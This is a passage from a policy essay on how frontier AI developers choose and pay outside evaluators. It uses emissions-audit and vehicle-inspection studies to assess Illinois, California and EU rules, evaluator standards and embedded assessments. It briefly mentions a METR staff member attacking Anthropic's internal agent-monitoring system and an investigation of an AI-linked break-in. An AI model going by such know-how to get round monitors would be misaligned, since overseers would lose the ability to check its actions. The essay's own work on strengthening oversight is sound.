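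In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After allowing for the cars' age, mileage and model, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that is slightly more than 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. They estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

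Nobody watched the garages cheat, so the case for fraud depends on where the effect appears:

- Garages that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, did not pass more vehicles when they had neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- Rivals raised pass rates for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, but had almost no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on the older cars and only one on the newer ones, so the older cars were easier to pass this way.
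- Competition had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change garages.
- New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did.

These patterns are hard to explain by real differences between cars. Bennett and colleagues still caution that the results aren't definitively causal, because garages choose where to open.

The study supports the view that a flat fee is not enough. New York's garages couldn't compete on price, so they had more reason to compete by giving customers the result they wanted. The finding about new garages is also a warning for AI evaluation, since many evaluators are young organisations trying to win their first large clients.

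### Reform outside the trial

Gujarat adopted the reforms. According to 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and cited the study in the revised scheme of January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's account gives no later measurements of the auditors' accuracy. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

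India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government officer's, the officer's is final. The rules also allow auditors to do audits that a company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. At the end of December 2025, the ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme.

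Researchers have extended the argument to carbon offsets, credits that companies buy to compensate for their emissions. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles attribute auditors' failure to stop poor credits to economic incentives and unconscious bias. If bias is partly unconscious, telling AI evaluators to be honest will do little. The Gujarat trial is encouraging because the same firms became more accurate when their incentives changed.

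### What AI developers and regulators could copy

Two proposals for AI would take the choice or payment of auditors away from the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for paying auditors in a way that doesn't make them directly dependent on the audited company, and for making this change before the sector grows much further. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed pooled fund includes most of what the trial tested, but would select evaluators by competitive bidding instead of at random.

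Repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second team could re-run a random sample of an evaluator's tests, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available. The sample would have to cover a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. An auditor who falsified reports for 15 factories, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, would have about a 96% chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 0.96). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that tested two models a year would have only a 36% chance of a repeat check that year (1 − 0.8^2). With so few models, it would make sense to repeat part of almost every evaluation.

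But repeating a test is less conclusive for AI than for smoke. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the concentration of particles in a boiler's smoke and compare it with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A model's ability to help build a weapon has no agreed unit, and few people can test for it. Two teams may get different results because one prompted the model better, or they may reach the same wrong result because they used the same flawed test.

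This also makes an accuracy bonus risky. In Gujarat, matching the second reading was nearly the same as reporting the truth. An AI evaluator paid to match a second team would do best by running the standard tests that team was likely to run, and would have little reason to look for an unusual danger.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from a 2012 paper by Rahman. In it, the supervisor secretly changes what the monitor is observing and sees whether the monitor reports the change. For AI, an administrator could occasionally send evaluators a model with a known dangerous ability.

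Random assignment is harder with AI evaluators because fewer are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. In AI, a specialist in biological weapons can't simply replace one in hacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that many experts own shares in the leading AI companies, so recusal would shrink the pool further. If a subject has three qualified evaluators and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left to choose between at random, and the developer will soon know both well.

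Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. For markets like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. That would save time before each launch but also give friendships and informal favours longer to develop.

### The client's own competence

The trial did not test whether relying on outsiders weakens in-house judgement. It measured auditors' reports and factories' emissions, but not how well the factories' engineers understood their own pollution. Engineers at the dirtiest factories may have known what they were releasing. Both groups of factories also had outside auditors, so the trial did not compare them with factories that had to judge their emissions alone.

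Random assignment could help answer that question for AI developers, as it could for METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. An administrator could randomly choose which dangers outsiders test for each new model, then check whether the staff's own predictions of the results get worse for the dangers that outsiders test most often.

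## Rules on outside evaluation in Illinois, the EU and industry standards

In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate once factories no longer chose and paid them. Under the first laws on outside evaluation of AI, developers still choose and pay their evaluators. The laws go further on what evaluators can see and what developers must disclose. Under the EU's rules, developers are also expected to have qualified evaluators of their own.

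### Illinois: an audit of the developer's promises

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though large developers already need one under California law.

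The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, applies these duties to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Their frameworks must deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each company sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a risk.

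The Illinois law requires an auditor to check once a year whether a developer has complied with the part of the law on frameworks, which includes following the framework it wrote. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or assess whether a threshold is sensible, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* gives the impression that auditors will test how dangerous the models are. A company with strict thresholds could therefore fail and face a fine where one with lax thresholds could pass, so developers have a reason to promise less.

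Anthropic's February risk report shows what such an audit could miss. If a framework called for a staff survey once the tests had reached their limit, the auditor could confirm that the survey took place without checking whether the answers supported a "very low" rating. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might lead an auditor to examine the evidence, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

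The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The text doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a bad report, as Vale replaced Potamos. It also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would.

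Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The text doesn't mention access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test might have to argue that such access was reasonably necessary.

The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. An auditor could therefore ask whether anyone at the company is able to reject a contractor's findings, but the law does not require this. It also sets no minimum level of in-house expertise like the one British inspectors expect of a nuclear operator. The law is clearer about responsibility for the conclusions, since the lead auditor must sign to certify the results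 and the developer remains liable if it breaks its own framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to read the full version. The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. METR's autumn report on Anthropic showed how much evidence redactions can remove. The law also protects a developer's employees who report serious dangers to the state, but has no such provision for auditors. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could be in the same position as PPD in the Ketek trial.

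A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law also depends on there being qualified auditors. It requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI safety has no agreed standards yet. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Developers may prefer a compliance audit to a test of dangerous capabilities, but a law isn't necessarily weak because the companies it regulates support it.

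### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not require an audit. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require one either (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, before or when they deploy a new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. Illinois copied the rule. A developer can comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators, or, if it did use them, by publishing a short summary that leaves out who paid, how long the tests lasted and which version of the model the evaluators had. Requiring those three facts would add little work for developers and make the disclosure much more useful.

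### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not require outside evaluators. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers what the Act calls systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

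Signatories must have independent external evaluators test for these risks in addition to doing their own evaluations. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that counts as safe. It must score about the same or lower on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect materially greater risk.
- The developer can't find a qualified evaluator, despite starting its search early. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

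The first exception should rarely cover a new flagship model, because these usually outperform their predecessors. But the developer's own staff apply the criteria, so a company with poor in-house judgement could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need an outsider. The second exception would be easier to abuse. A developer could offer an impossible timetable and then report that nobody suitable had applied, though it would have to justify this to the European AI Office.

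A think tank called interface had proposed almost the same exemption, with a four-week search, while the Code was still in draft. It also wanted an accreditation scheme for evaluators. Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice by citing the evaluator's expertise, information security and willingness to protect confidential information, but these criteria don't cover payment.

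The Code is more specific than the Illinois law about access. Evaluators must have "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access would range from black-box to white-box, depending on what the evaluation needs. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder for developers to learn the questions and train a model to pass.

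Evaluators must also have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The Code's figure of at least 20 business days is guidance, so a shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code.

The Code does more than Illinois's rules to make the developer responsible for its conclusion. Before placing a model on the market, the company must write a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and states which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. The report must also explain whether and how outside findings influenced the decision. A company that only repeated an evaluator's verdict would struggle to write it. The company remains responsible even when it hires someone else to do the testing, as the sponsor of a drug trial does.

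The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would rarely reveal a problem as uncommon as the Irregular break-ins, but the office can request more, which gives it some access to the raw data that Illinois officials don't have. The office may not receive outside evaluators' own reports, because developers only have to include them as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

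### What the EU expects of a developer's own staff

The phrase "in addition to" means that a signatory can't replace its own evaluations with an outsider's. The people who run evaluations must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests that they could show this with a relevant PhD, experience designing a widely used test, or three years' work in the field.

Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how well the company does so, and assuring the board that the process is adequate. In a large company that follows the Code's recommended structure, the executive in charge of monitoring can't also run research or product development. Managers must give everyone assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

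The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is meant to clarify these duties and includes a checklist for developers. It focuses on how to divide responsibility, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. Developers evidently still needed help working out who is responsible for a risk more than a year after the Code appeared.

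The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring developers to be intelligent customers, but it doesn't require their staff to be able to repeat an outsider's tests or to show that they have ever rejected a contractor's report. A developer must get independent checks on its security measures if its "internal expertise is inadequate", but the Code doesn't require it to rebuild that expertise. Outside review is a sensible temporary remedy, but a company that relies on it permanently may be unable to judge the reviews it receives.

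The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a $300 million fine, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

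These powers are useful only if the regulator can understand what it reads. After finishing their work, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and change how it recruits. Without enough specialists, the office could become as dependent on developers as the FAA was on Boeing.

### The evaluators' own standard

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard as covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. Disclosure is a weak point if Bak-Coleman is right about donors' stakes.

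The standard has no legal force, and a developer that dislikes its conditions can look for an evaluator who doesn't follow them. But there are few qualified evaluators. If most of them insisted on the same conditions, a developer would find it harder to ignore those conditions than it was to proceed without Apollo. In the EU, if every evaluator refused a developer's terms, the developer might try to claim that it could find no qualified evaluator, so the AI Office would need to check what terms it had offered.

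AEF-1 can help readers decide whether to trust an evaluator, but it can't make a developer employ anyone who understands the findings, or prevent executives from treating a favourable report as conclusive.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to models for testing up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). That period is close to the EU's 20 business days, and government testers don't depend on fees from developers. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the tests cover or how they affect a release.

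### Levels of assurance

Readers of a system card often can't tell whether an outside review involved a few days of prompting or a thorough investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an evaluator receives.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors mostly examine a particular system and depend heavily on what the company tells them. This matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

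The levels would make some existing limits easier to see. For example, METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and a stated level could have shown readers how much the conclusion depended on trusting the company.

Ruling out deception would not be enough, however. Anthropic didn't know that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors, so an auditor could have found its staff honest and still missed the gap. Audits at higher levels examine more of a company's systems and would be more likely to reveal it.

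The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that assumed a model had no internet access would lapse if the model were given access. This would make it harder for executives to rely on an old certificate, provided someone at the company was tracking the assumptions.

To prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms and waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms. It also proposes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Boards and executives would receive the full report, which would have helped at Vale if its leaders did see only the certificate.

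None of the paper's eight design principles requires the developer to keep its own experts. Auditors would examine how the company makes safety decisions and could criticise a lack of expertise, but they could also give a high level of assurance to a process that relied mostly on contractors' expertise. The paper warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Requiring the developer's staff to write down their own conclusion before seeing the auditor's would reduce that danger.

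### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting these assessments now. Its main argument is that some risks depend on how a company uses models internally, which an outsider sending prompts through an API can't see. It is also safer to show someone sensitive systems in a supervised office than to send the material elsewhere.

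The first pilot supports this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Although they were on site, they could not query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

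Kalkar and colleagues object that embedding evaluators makes it seem normal to evaluate AI on the developer's terms. The company lets the evaluators in, controls what they see and can end the arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues fear that independent evaluation will come to serve developers' needs at the expense of the public and of other businesses that use AI.

Supporters point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, meat production and banking. The comparison supports having evaluators work on site at the developer, but it also suggests that the law should stop the developer from removing them, as it stops banks from removing their supervisors.

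Better contracts could settle part of the dispute. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give a reason for refusing any request for access. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. These reporting terms are much stricter than those in Anthropic's agreement for METR's autumn assessment.

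Contracts do less to limit the influence of working relationships. The proposal favours continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly, but evaluators who stay for years may begin to think like the developer's staff. Replacing them regularly would weaken those ties, though some knowledge of the company's systems would be lost. If someone other than the developer chose the replacements, evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

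The proposal is strong on responsibility. A named senior employee would have to review the findings and oversee the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and then to a government body if the company still didn't act.

It covers keeping in-house expertise in less detail. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. If a developer cut its internal risk team, few employees might be left whose access could set that standard. A permanent outside team could also encourage staff to stop looking for faults, as QinetiQ's presence seems to have reassured the Nimrod team. A developer could check for this by having its own staff attack a monitoring system before the evaluators do, sealing their results, and then comparing the two lists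 of weaknesses.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a proposed kind of licensed expert body that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Some governments are already creating licences for them, though many of the standards they would apply don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues list these measures in the United States:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest step |
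|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs, which must have the designation by 2028 | Passed in September 2026 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs | Passed in May 2026 |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Has a state commission study whether IVOs would work | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Would create a voluntary licence | Introduced in December 2025 |
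| Great American AI Act | Would license IVOs, mainly through the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Discussion draft in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Would require large developers to have an IVO assessment every six months | Introduced in July 2026 |

Licensing could keep out incompetent or compromised evaluators, but developers could still choose among the licensed ones. Under the federal discussion draft, developers would hire their own IVO, so they could favour the most lenient. California doesn't require developers to use an IVO, so those that expect a good result will be the most willing to do so, and the public may see mostly favourable findings even if every IVO is honest.

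Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a specified model version, use and set of conditions, and to list what the IVO did not examine. A new version would need another review. These limits would help prevent a company from using one favourable result to advertise a whole family of models.

A simple statement that a model meets the requirements can still easily replace judgement, as the stability certificate for the Brumadinho dam did. The scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs) that Kalkar and colleagues describe leaves other bodies to decide the wider question of which risks need regulation. But it doesn't require the developer to keep staff who could explain why its model passed. A licensing law could add that requirement by making the developer submit its own reasoning for the IVO to challenge.

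Congress could also override the state laws before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. The House discussion draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Illinois law lets developers comply by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. If Congress overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits, the audit requirement could disappear.
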